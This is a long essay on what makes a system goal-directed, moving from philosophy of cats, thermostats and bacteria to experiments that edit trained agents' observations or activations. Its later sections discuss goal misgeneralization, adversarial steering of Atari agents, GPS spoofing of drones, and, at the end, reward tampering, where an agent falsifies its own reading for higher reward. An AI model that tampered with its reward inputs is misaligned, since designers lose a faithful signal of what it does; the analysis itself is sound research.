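In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people pursue things that do not exist. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone, which could not have sent them any signals. Scheffler's best-known example is a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. Okasha mentions a similar case of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. If purpose needs signals from the goal, none of this behavior should count as purposeful.

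Even when there is a mouse in the hole, the cat responds to a smell, a scratching noise or a memory of yesterday rather than to the mouse directly. These signs usually accompany a mouse, but today the hole is empty. The cat is much like a thermostat with a lamp beside it, because both act on a false indication. This suggests a small repair to the 1943 account: a purposeful system needs signals that normally accompany its goal.

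An experimenter could create the same situation by rubbing used mouse bedding around a hole that has never held a mouse. If the cat moved to that hole, and ignored the old one after someone had washed it, then the smell had kept it there. This would show that the cat acts on an indication, but not that it controls anything. Crouching does not weaken the smell, so the reading never recovers, as with the heater that relied on an outdoor sensor.

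Scheffler also pointed out that a crouching cat might equally be waiting for a bird, and would certainly turn to a bowl of cream if one appeared. The fact that it would chase a mouse therefore does not show that a mouse is its goal. Falsifying the signals helps somewhat, because it separates what keeps the cat there now from what else would attract it. Washing away the smell of mouse would end the crouching, whereas there is no smell of cream to wash away. However, the experiment cannot show whether the cat is after mice or after anything small that smells like one.

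### Mistakes

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in the 1980s that the capacity for error is a mark of representation. Natural signs cannot be wrong. If only measles causes a certain kind of spot, the spots mean measles, and if something else can also cause them, they never meant measles. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to indicate the amount of fuel, and it keeps that function when the needle sticks. Dretske proposed that a state represents something when it has the function of indicating it.

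One of his examples was magnetic bacteria, which a magnet can lead into water with too much oxygen for them. The example fits the sensor test awkwardly, because dead cells also turn with the field. If something in the bacterium misrepresents which way is down, it is not a sensor that the bacterium reads and then acts on.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) finds mistakes throughout biology. Platelets, the blood cells that start clotting after an injury, have no receptor for injuries. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injured blood vessel exposes. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence without an injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. The paper calls the sequence a marker, a physical thing that indicates something the organism needs to act on.

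One argument is that organisms have to rely on markers of what they need. Food can take hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that stopped eating only when its tissues had enough would overeat badly. Instead, it stops partly because its stomach is stretched. In experiments by the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, toads approached a plain rectangle that moved along its longer axis, as a worm does, although there was no food. Other species have evolved mimicry that exploits such responses by biasing an animal's sensors. The Venus flytrap smells of food to flies, and some flowers attract flies by looking like wounded insects.

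Markers are also arbitrary. A different sequence of amino acids would work just as well if it reliably appeared with injuries, and a monkey can learn to treat a light as a sign of fruit juice. An engineer can likewise replace a thermostat's metal strip with an electronic component and the room will still settle at 20 degrees, but nobody can make a similar substitution in the bowl.

However, Hill and colleagues also include systems that are not controllers. Eating stretches the stomach, and the stretching ends the eating, so that marker is part of a feedback loop. The collagen sequence starts a clot, but they think it unlikely that clotting stops because of feedback about whether it has worked. A false marker that sets off a clot shows that platelets act on an indication, but not that they keep any quantity near a value.

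Errors can also arise after sensing. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* discusses a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget observed in infants. A baby who has found a toy several times in one place watches someone hide it in another, then reaches for the first place. The baby saw where the toy went, so a false reading doesn't explain the mistake. A system may therefore be able to make mistakes other than being fooled by a sensor.

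It is harder to decide whether there has been a mistake at all. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that swim up and down each day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can discover with artificial lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha keeps this distinction but corrects the biology, since the plankton probably benefit by avoiding predators.

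Suppose a lamp drives the plankton to the wrong depth. For Wright, they have reached their goal, because the light is as it should be. In the terms of Hill and his co-authors, light is only a marker of the goal, so the plankton have made a mistake. Both views fit the same movement and the same light reading, so an experimenter can show that plankton act on light, but has to decide on other grounds whether light is their goal.

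### Regulation by a separate subsystem

The philosophical distinction closest to the sensor test comes from biology. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) complain that biologists use the word "regulation" for almost anything that compensates for a disturbance, including simple chemical systems that shift back towards equilibrium. They distinguish two ways a living cell can cope with a disturbance. In dynamic stability, the tightly connected parts of a network, such as the enzymes and chemicals of a metabolic pathway, absorb the disturbance together. In regulation, a dedicated subsystem that takes no part in the basic work of making the cell's components responds to the disturbance by changing what the rest of the cell does.

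Their first example is bacteria swimming towards food. Receptors on the cell respond to a chemical outside and act on a signalling protein called CheY. In one of its states, CheY attaches to the motors that turn the bacterium's tail-like flagella. The motors then reverse, and the bacterium tumbles. Metabolism supplies the energy and builds the parts, but it does not operate the signal. Adler's mutants are good evidence for this separation, because they gathered around a sugar they could not use.

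Bich and colleagues also explain why a cell would need such an arrangement. In a network without a specialised subsystem, a response has to spread through many local interactions, which is slow, especially in a large network. Such a network also has difficulty producing a different response to each kind of disturbance. A specialised subsystem can select the right response quickly.

If a subsystem is separate in this way, an experimenter can mislead it without first changing what it regulates, so regulation should usually produce a positive result in the sensor test. But a positive result does not show that a system has a separate regulator. In many pathways, the final product binds to an early enzyme and slows it down. A similar molecule that bound to the enzyme but could not do the product's work would cause the cell to make too little of the product. That would be a positive result, yet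 the enzyme makes some of the cell's components, so it does not seem to be a dedicated regulator. The Watt governor also gives a positive result without a separate sensor.

Regulation also often switches a cell from one way of working to another instead of holding a quantity steady. Gut bacteria make enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present, and laboratories routinely trigger this response with a synthetic molecule that resembles lactose but that the cells cannot digest. The molecule fools the cells, but there is no settling value to measure. To establish regulation in Bich and his co-authors' sense, an experimenter must trace the parts as well as bias the signal. If no false signal has any effect, dynamic stability becomes the more likely explanation.

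### Direction from outside

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, think that looking inside a system is the wrong way to start searching for its goals. On their field theory, something larger surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. A sunflower has mechanisms for turning its head, but the information about where the sun is comes from the light. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line. What counts as outside depends on whether one considers the whole organism or a single cell. In a fruit fly embryo, cells release molecules that form gradients across the whole embryo. These gradients are inside the fly but outside each cell they guide.

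McShea and Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, because gravity guides it from wherever it starts, but they consider it only slightly goal-directed. The ball is one object in one field, whereas the beetle contains many levels of guided parts.

The sensor test does not contradict McShea and Babcock. If an experimenter in a planetarium turned the projected Milky Way by 30 degrees, the beetle would presumably roll its dung ball about 30 degrees off course, and they could say that a different field had guided it. To falsify only the beetle's reading, the experimenter would have to leave the sky as it was and put something like a prism in front of the beetle's eyes. The ball on their list has nothing between it and the field that an experimenter could alter. A positive result would therefore reveal one of the extra levels that they say the beetle has, and a negative result would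 not remove the ball from their list.

McShea and Babcock's claim that the field supplies the direction is less convincing. Staddon's light-seeking and light-avoiding animals head in opposite directions under the same lamp, so the light cannot determine whether an animal approaches or avoids it. Hill and his co-authors make a similar objection using *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that finds food by smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and worms approach them at first but learn to avoid the smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the difference must be in the worm. McShea and Babcock do not deny that internal mechanisms matter, and the two sides might agree that an animal gets information about where things are from its surroundings, while the animal itself determines how it responds.

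Lee and McShea measure persistence and plasticity without drawing a line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. Persistence is how much more often than chance a system moves towards its goal after being deflected. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of the system's path, from various starting distances, with that of a straight path to the goal. They applied both measures to bacteria in a chemical gradient and to a person following a source of heat.

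In one example, a torpedo follows the sounds of passing whales and then returns to its course. The sounds cause a false sensor reading, while a current that pushed the torpedo sideways would be a disturbance. The persistence measure treats the two alike because it ignores what caused the deflection. A marble creeping down a bowl of honey would get the highest possible score on both measures, above a bacterium that stops to tumble.

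This does not refute Lee and McShea, who say that their measures cannot identify goal-directed systems and that goal-directedness may have more than two components. Bias response could be another component. It also varies by degree, so adding it would keep their scale continuous while recording a difference between the marble and a controller that persistence and plasticity do not capture.

### When "what would happen if" goes wrong

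If a cat can have a goal and fail to reach it, its actual behaviour cannot define the goal. Tugby argues that defining the goal by what the cat would do in other circumstances also fails, for the same reasons as similar definitions of properties like fragility.

One problem is that a thing can have a disposition it would not show when tested. Suppose a live wire is attached to a device that cuts off the power as soon as anything touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone touched it. Similarly, a cat may be waiting for a mouse even though its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a foam dish would squeak if struck, and an irritated neighbour would then tear it apart. The dish would break if struck, yet it is not fragile.

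The claim that a controller would settle elsewhere if its sensor were biased is open to the same objections. A controller that ignores implausible readings resembles the wire, because testing it switches off the response. A dead bacterium that turns with a magnet resembles the dish, because it gives the expected result for another reason. The philosopher David Lewis proposed repairing such definitions by requiring the object to keep the relevant internal properties during the test. Experimenters do something similar when they disturb the variable directly to check that the loop is still working.

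Tugby replies that other counterexamples remain. Boron rods can stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium, much as bitter weather can keep a working heater at full power. Adding "unless something prevents it" would make the definition empty. This is a serious problem for a definition that has to cover every possible system, but a smaller one in a laboratory, where experimenters only have to rule out obstacles that could plausibly affect the system they are testing.

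Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems, one that explains how they would behave and is distinct from that behavior. A similar view of control explains the test's failures. On this view, a system is a controller because it acts on a reading. Falsifying the reading usually shifts the value at which a controller settles, but some controllers may not show this shift, and a shift may have another cause.

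### The thermostat as the hard case

A good thermostat passes every check, with a bias response close to one. Anyone who thinks being fooled by a sensor is enough for having a goal must say that the thermostat has one. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have agreed, as would Nagel.

Suppose someone mounts a thermostat above a radiator, so that it shows 20 degrees while the room stays at 16. If its goal is whatever it actually holds steady, then its goal is to keep its own sensor at 20, and it is succeeding. A lamp that warms the sensor is just another disturbance. The thermostat is failing if its goal is to keep the room at 20, but the reason for choosing that goal is that the owner wants a warm room. Dretske accepted that instruments get their functions from the people who use them, and he looked to evolution and learning for functions that do not depend on a user.

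In Bedau's view, a system has a goal only if its behavior has value. A marble in a bowl has no goal because its return to the middle does nobody any good. Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, much like the organ a shrimp has. The marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because it serves a creature that benefits from staying upright.

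The sensor test can explain much of this change without mentioning value. The creature now acts on the marble's position, so a magnet held near a steel marble would tip the creature over. Bedau expects this kind of reply and answers that a marble inside any larger system, such as a complicated solar system, would still have no goal. But a solar system does not use the marble as a sensor, so the contrast between it and the creature is not enough to show that value makes the difference.

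The two explanations differ more clearly in the case of an abandoned house. If the thermostat keeps heating a house to which nobody will ever return, it no longer benefits anyone, but its bias response is the same as on the day the family left. By Bedau's standard it no longer has a goal, while a supporter of feedback would say that nothing relevant has changed. No experiment on the heating can settle which is right.

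For Barandiaran and Rama, what counts as success depends on what the system needs to keep itself going. A heart that pumps too slowly is failing because the rest of the body, on which the heart also depends, needs it to pump faster. This gives a reason to treat Barbour's rabbit differently from the thermostat. If the rabbit's temperature falls too far, the rabbit dies, along with its temperature-sensing cells, whereas a thermostat is no worse off in a cold room. Barandiaran and Rama also expect a goal-directed system to try alternatives and to abandon a goal in an orderly way, but a thermostat with a broken furnace keeps signaling for heat indefinitely.

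Okasha's preferred candidate for what makes a system goal-directed is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. He doubts that behaviour alone can identify a goal, and suspects that people may group goal-directed systems together only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. The sensor test gives evidence about a different inner state, the one that registers current conditions. A thermostat with a dial also has a part that represents the target temperature, such as 20 degrees. A Watt governor can be fooled too, but no part of it represents the speed to which it returns. A system can therefore test positive without representing a goal.

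Animal psychologists have a more demanding test, which Okasha takes from Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the food unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing because it wanted the food, and if it continues, the pressing is a habit. The conditioning changes how much the rat values the food but not its view of the lever. Dickinson also requires that the rat be able to learn when the food starts to depend on a different action, a requirement Okasha considers too strict.

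It is hard to know how to apply the first of these tests to a thermostat. Its owner can turn the dial down and the room will cool, but the owner is the one who has stopped wanting a warm room.

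## What do trained agents do when their observations are edited?

The makers of a trained software agent choose what to reward, but they don't set its target as directly as an owner sets a thermostat, so they have to work out from its behaviour what it has learned to head for. Such agents suit the sensor test because an experimenter can change their input number by number and record exactly where they go.

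In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the picture on a game's screen, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, which is the true condition of the environment, and the environment sometimes returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, which calculates the action using up to millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers usually stop training before they test an agent, so the policy stays the same while they change something else.

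Experimenters can intervene on a trained agent in three places. They can change the environment, for instance by moving the goal, and the agent's observation then reflects the change accurately. They can edit the observation, which leaves the environment as it was but gives the agent false information about it. This is like putting a lamp beside a thermostat. They can also edit the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between observation and action, which is more like switching on the warmth-sensing neurons in a mouse's brain.

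### Three policies in a corridor

Suppose an agent can move left, move right or stay put in a corridor of 11 cells. It starts in cell 1, the goal is cell 8, and a sensor reports which cell it is in. During training, each run ends with a reward when the agent reaches the goal. At least three policies always succeed. The first moves right when the reading is below 8, moves left when it is above 8, and stays put at 8. The second always moves right. The third moves right seven times and then stops. To tell them apart, the experimenter lets the run continue after the agent reaches cell 8.

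| What the experimenter does | Steers by the reading | Always moves right | Takes seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Carries the agent back 3 cells after it stops | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Makes the reading 2 too high | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Makes the reading 4 too low | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The agent that always moves right recovers from being carried back just as fully as the agent that steers by the reading, because the wall at the end of its corridor works like the bottom of the bowl. A reading 2 too high separates the two, because the steering agent stops at cell 6 and the other still goes to cell 11. A reading 4 too low does not separate them. The steering agent would have to reach cell 12 to see an 8, so it also ends up against the wall, with a reading of 7. The agent that takes seven steps resembles the desert ants, which ran a distance fixed by their outward journey.

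A fourth policy might look at a picture of the corridor and move towards the goal wherever it appears. If the experimenter draws the goal in cell 6 while leaving the real one in cell 8, this agent stops at 6, as did the agent whose reading was 2 too high. Similarly, turning a thermostat down by two degrees has the same effect as making it read two degrees too high.

### Reversing a learned direction

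*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment close to this with a robot in a U-shaped maze. One part of the agent supplies a direction to travel in, and another part, the actor, uses it to choose actions. The experimenters changed only the direction, keeping the trained policy, the starting conditions and the actor's distance input the same. Across 504 combinations of three policies, 42 start-goal pairs and four initial headings, the robot succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time with the learned direction and 0.2 per cent with the direction reversed.

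A thermostat wired backwards would also drive the temperature away from its target, by heating a room that is already too warm. But a robot confused by a strange input would fail too, and the success rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A second task, in which a robot had to push a puck to a goal, helps to separate them. Reversing the direction in the robot's observations cut its success from 35.9 per cent to 2.9 per cent, but it still touched the puck frequently. It had kept part of its skill and lost the part that depended on the direction.

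The experimenters also gave the robot the direction to a wrong goal, which reduced success substantially. Recording how often the robot then reached the wrong goal would be closer to the sensor test, because it would show where the robot ends up when its observations are edited.

This was an observation edit only if the actor alone counts as the agent, since the direction is an input to the actor. The full agent still saw the maze accurately, so for it the edit was internal.

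*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that learn to describe each state with a list of numbers and head for states whose description resembles the goal's. When the experimenters started an agent closer to the goal, it went to the nearest region with a description like the goal's, even when a shorter path led straight to the real goal. They then took an environment with four rooms and replaced the description of every state in one room with the negative of the goal's. The agent avoided that room, in training and afterwards, and found other routes to the goal. The edit changed the agent's internal description but not the room itself, so it shows that the description steers the agent.

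### Robots and drones with a false position

A robot arm whose joint sensor has a false zero is a physical version of the corridor. Suppose a policy tells a joint to turn to 30 degrees and the sensor reads 4 degrees too high. The joint's controller turns it until the sensor reads 30, which leaves the true angle at 26. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models this fault as a constant offset and points out that the joint readings then look exactly as they did in training. Only the camera can reveal the error. If instead the joint overshot and the sensor were accurate, the readings would show the error.

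*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) illustrates how the same command puts the hand of a miscalibrated robot in the wrong place. It also describes a partial remedy, commanding changes in angle instead of absolute angles. If one robot reads 20 degrees where another reads 24, a command to turn by 10 degrees still turns both by the same amount. A policy that uses the camera to decide how much further to turn could then reach the right place despite the false zero, like the person steering a robot arm by camera.

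Policies that receive both camera images and joint readings may favour the joint readings. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) finds that robots trained by copying demonstrations, not from reward, relied too heavily on their joint readings and stuck to the paths they had seen in training. New policies trained without those readings succeeded far more often in unfamiliar positions. The average success rate rose from 0 to 85 per cent for changes in height and from 6 to 64 per cent for horizontal changes. These results are evidence of what the robots had learned to use, but the experimenters trained new policies instead of editing the input of an existing one.

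A radio transmitter that imitates satellite signals can give a drone a false position. The drone in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) steers by a depth camera and by its distance and direction from the target, which it calculates from its estimated position. If that estimate is always 10 metres too far east, the drone will calculate that it has arrived when it is 10 metres west of the target, provided that no obstacle gets in the way.

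Jung and colleagues looked for collisions rather than where the drone would settle. When the drone is near an obstacle, their program tries false positions until one makes the policy fly into the obstacle. The attack changes only the position reading, so it is a true observation edit, but the false position varies to suit the attacker. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses a false position that stays constant throughout each flight, the steady offset that the sensor test requires.

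### Navigation agents that stop short

The most useful measurements of where agents stop come from indoor navigation. In PointGoal navigation, a simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar building and receives the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point. It moves forward in 25-centimetre steps, turns in 10-degree steps, and decides when to stop. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) defines one of the standard measures, the remaining distance to the goal when the agent stops. This corresponds closely to the settling value in the sensor test.

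*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) compares agents on 994 routes in 14 scanned buildings. An agent that always received its true position stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal on 94.8 per cent of routes, and its average final distance from the goal was 0.39 metres. Another agent estimated its movements by comparing successive camera images, so its errors added up. It succeeded on 53.5 per cent of routes, and its average final distance was 0.96 metres. It still travelled efficiently in roughly the right direction, scoring 0.81 for partial progress against the first agent's 0.87. Datta and colleagues explain that it stopped too early because it estimated that it had arrived.

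A simpler agent in the same study assumed that each forward move covered 25 centimetres, which is wrong whenever the robot bumps into something. If it pushes against a sofa for four moves while facing the goal, it will estimate its position as a metre too far forward and stop a metre short. The agent cannot detect this error. It succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time.

These agents differed in their training as well as their readings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readings. Datta and colleagues came closer to isolating it by adding errors measured on a real robot to their robot's movements. An agent whose position estimator had learned from accurate movements then stopped 3.35 metres from the goal on average. When they retrained only the estimator and tested the same navigation policy in the same buildings, the average distance fell to 2.00 metres because the policy received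 different readings.

The success rate rose only from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent because the new estimator still made errors. These errors varied from route to route. The study reports average distances but does not check whether each robot missed the goal in the direction opposite to its estimation error. Anyone with the recorded paths could check this. If the policy steers by the estimate, a final estimate half a metre too far north should leave the robot half a metre south of the goal.

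Removing the position sensor is less informative than falsifying it. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, report that agents' success rate fell from 99.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent in a realistic setting, which removed the position sensor but also added errors to the cameras and movements. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) helps to separate these causes. An agent with unreliable cameras and movements but a perfect position reading succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, so the missing position reading was probably the main cause of the drop.

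### The coin at the end of the level

Some of the best-known experiments on what agents pursue changed the environment rather than the agent's observations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end.

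This experiment changed the environment, and the agent still saw the coin where it really was. Like Adler's experiment with bacteria and sugar, it separated two things that had always gone together, the coin and the end of the level, and showed that the agent was heading for the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes collect it by accident, because it lies on the way. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real one slightly less often, so the coin may have had some influence.

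They also tested what the agent treated as the end of the level by making the final wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. It had learned something like the corridor policy that always moves right. It still acted on what it saw, since it dodged obstacles that differed from level to level. An agent can therefore depend on its observations at every step without any observation that makes it stop.

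The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to situations in which the agent was just in front of the wall, but the policy made the agent run past it. A researcher who used the critic to find the agent's target would have found the wrong place.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that performance improved greatly when only 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. In the corridor, training runs that started in cell 10 would also have ruled out the policy that always moves right.

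A trained agent can confuse one object with another, as well as an object with a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Language models used as agents also respond to objects that no longer matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent on a grid picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs although there was no door to open. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

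### False cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited the activations of another agent that Langosco's group had trained. The agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese roughly 71 per cent of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after the experimenters controlled for path length.

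Mini and colleagues examined 128 grids of activations, each with 256 numbers, about halfway through the agent's network. Eleven of these grids had high values at the position of the cheese. In one of the eleven, they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers, setting it to a large positive value at a point that corresponded to another part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.

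They also ran a good equivalent of a sham control, replacing the values in all eleven grids with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The replacement therefore had some effect by itself, but most of the effect depended on where the false cheese was.

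The edits worked only partly. The experimenters measured their effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to the chosen square. It was 0.647 with one edited grid, 0.695 with all eleven, and higher still when they moved the real cheese. They inferred that unedited parts of the network also track the cheese, acting like an overlooked second sensor.

Mini and colleagues did not edit what the agent saw, but their comparison with real cheese comes close to doing so. Erasing the real cheese from the agent's picture and drawing one somewhere else would produce the same picture as actually moving the cheese. A policy that responds only to the current picture must act the same way in both cases, at least until the agent arrives. For objects that affect nothing until the agent touches them, we can therefore learn what a false picture would do by moving the object. This does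 not work for the agent's own position, because walls and obstacles affect a robot where it really is.

### Pong without an opponent

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play against the game's built-in opponent. Some agents were ordinary neural networks, and others used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that a person can read. The decision tree chose moves by comparing the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 0.99.

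To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The ball and the opponent behaved as before, so the edit changed only what the agents observed. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Maps of the ordinary networks' attention had previously highlighted both paddles and the ball, so the networks had seemed to be playing sensibly.

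Hiding the paddle blocks a reading instead of biasing it, so it has the same weakness as unplugging a sensor. An agent that had never seen a screen without an opponent might play badly for that reason alone. In a second version of the game, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This changes the environment, but the only unfamiliar thing is the broken link between paddle and ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. This result and the readable decision tree make reliance on the paddle a better explanation than unfamiliarity.

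A stronger test would be to show the agent the opponent's paddle 10 pixels above its true position. An agent that copies the opponent should then hold its own paddle about 10 pixels too high, and an agent that follows the ball should not.

Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the information their readable agents could use. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which shows that playing the game well does not require watching the opponent.

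### Choosing every action for the agent

An attacker can also steer an agent toward a chosen state by editing its observations. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested this in five Atari games in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They let the agent play to some point, saved the game, made a random series of moves, and took the final screen as their target. Then they restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that target.

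Their program used a model that predicts future screens to plan a series of actions leading to the target. It then altered the current picture very slightly to make the network prefer the first planned action. After the agent acted, the program planned again. In three of the five games, this brought the agent to the target more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted the screens less accurately.

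These are true observation edits, and they show that the agents' actions depend on the picture, but not what the agents were trying to reach. In the corridor, an attacker who knows one picture that makes the agent step left and another that makes it step right can steer it to any cell, even if the agent has no target. A steady false reading reveals more because the experimenter makes one change and then lets the agent move on its own.

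A constant change to the picture isn't enough for this test, though. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes a constant disturbance that lowered agents' performance more than one chosen frame by frame. But adding a fixed pattern to every picture does not make the agent appear to be two cells further along, so there is no particular place where it should stop.

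### Inputs that the agent has never seen

In the corridor, if the sensor reads 2 too high, an agent in cell 11 observes 13. It never saw a 13 in training, so its training doesn't determine how it will respond. It might continue sensibly, freeze, or move back and forth. An experimenter who saw it freeze in cell 11 might wrongly conclude that this cell is its target.

The Atari experiments by Blüml and colleagues show how easily agents trained on one game fail when that game is changed. They made games easier or changed their appearance by editing values in the game's memory, for example by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. About 130 people, who had 10 to 15 minutes of practice, did clearly better on 13 of 15 altered games. The strongest of the ordinary neural-network agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse.

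Most of these changes altered the game itself, but a change of colour is a useful control condition for an observation edit because it makes the picture unfamiliar while still showing every object in its true position. If an agent fails after a change of colour alone, its failure after a false position is weak evidence of where it was heading. The agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels were hardly affected by the colour change, so an experimenter could bias one of those positions with less risk of confusing the agent.

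Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent is still pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path would be if it were trying to reach one of the squares on a grid with how probable the path would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. The method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be. It gave 7 per cent to an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The same calculation would work after an observation edit, and a path that still looked goal-directed would probably end at a shifted target. They used the method only on a small grid because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

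An easier check is to try several offsets. With offsets of 1, 2 and 3, the corridor agent should stop at positions 7, 6 and 5. A network that has broken down is unlikely to produce such a regular series.

### Agents with a memory

An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions can notice when a new reading doesn't fit them. If it is in cell 4, takes one step to the right and sees 7, it has reason to distrust the sensor, like the controllers that reject implausible readings. If the offset is there from the first step, the readings go 3, 4, 5 as the agent moves right, and nothing looks wrong until it meets a wall in an unexpected place. Experimenters should therefore introduce the offset at the start of a run.

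Memory can also make an agent slow to accept a correct reading. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies agents that receive their observations as a growing record of the task. The experimenters collected cases in which agents neglected a new observation and kept an earlier belief, then added a description of the true state to the record. The agents' measured beliefs shifted from favouring the wrong state to favouring the right one, and the agents completed more of the tasks.

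The added description was true, so this was not a falsified reading, but the result is relevant to how to falsify one. An agent of this kind might ignore a false observation in the middle of a task yet act on the same false information when it is stated plainly in the record. A test that used only the false observation would then underestimate how much the agent depends on the information it is given. Older observations in the record also still describe the true state after the current one is edited, so a thorough test would edit them too.

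### The reading or the thing read

When an experimenter secretly adds 2 to the position reading, the corridor agent stops at cell 6. An agent pursuing a reading of 8 and an agent pursuing cell 8 itself would both stop there, so this result does not show which goal the agent has. The two goals would lead to different behavior only if the agent could falsify its own reading.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. They considered how idealised agents, which choose the best possible actions for their aims, would use it. An agent that seeks reward through its inputs would show itself the most rewarding inputs. An agent that tries to bring about a particular observation would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its observations correctly, since the box can make them perfectly predictable.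 An agent that seeks knowledge of the world would not use it, because the box would cut it off from anything new.

Suppose cell 3 of the corridor has a dial that adds 5 to the reading, and the agent is rewarded when the reading is 8. An agent in cell 3 can turn the dial in one step or walk to cell 8 in five. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, turning the dial is worth 0.9 of a reward and walking is worth 0.59. Turning the dial therefore earns the agent more discounted reward, although the designer wanted the agent to go to cell 8.

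*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) analyses this problem as tampering with the input to the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward. In its model, the agent's action can change the relation between the true state and that input. If this change leads to more reward, tampering may become useful to the agent as a means of getting it. The paper distinguishes this from rewriting the reward function itself and from influencing the people whose feedback trains it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that the paper's solutions work by removing the causal links that make tampering worthwhile.

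One way to do this is to base the reward on an estimate of the true state instead of the reading. Suppose the agent's estimate accounts for everything it has seen and done, including turning the dial. If the dial has added 5, a reading of 8 implies that the agent is in cell 3, so it gets no reward for staying. To earn the reward, it has to walk to cell 8, where the reading will be 13.

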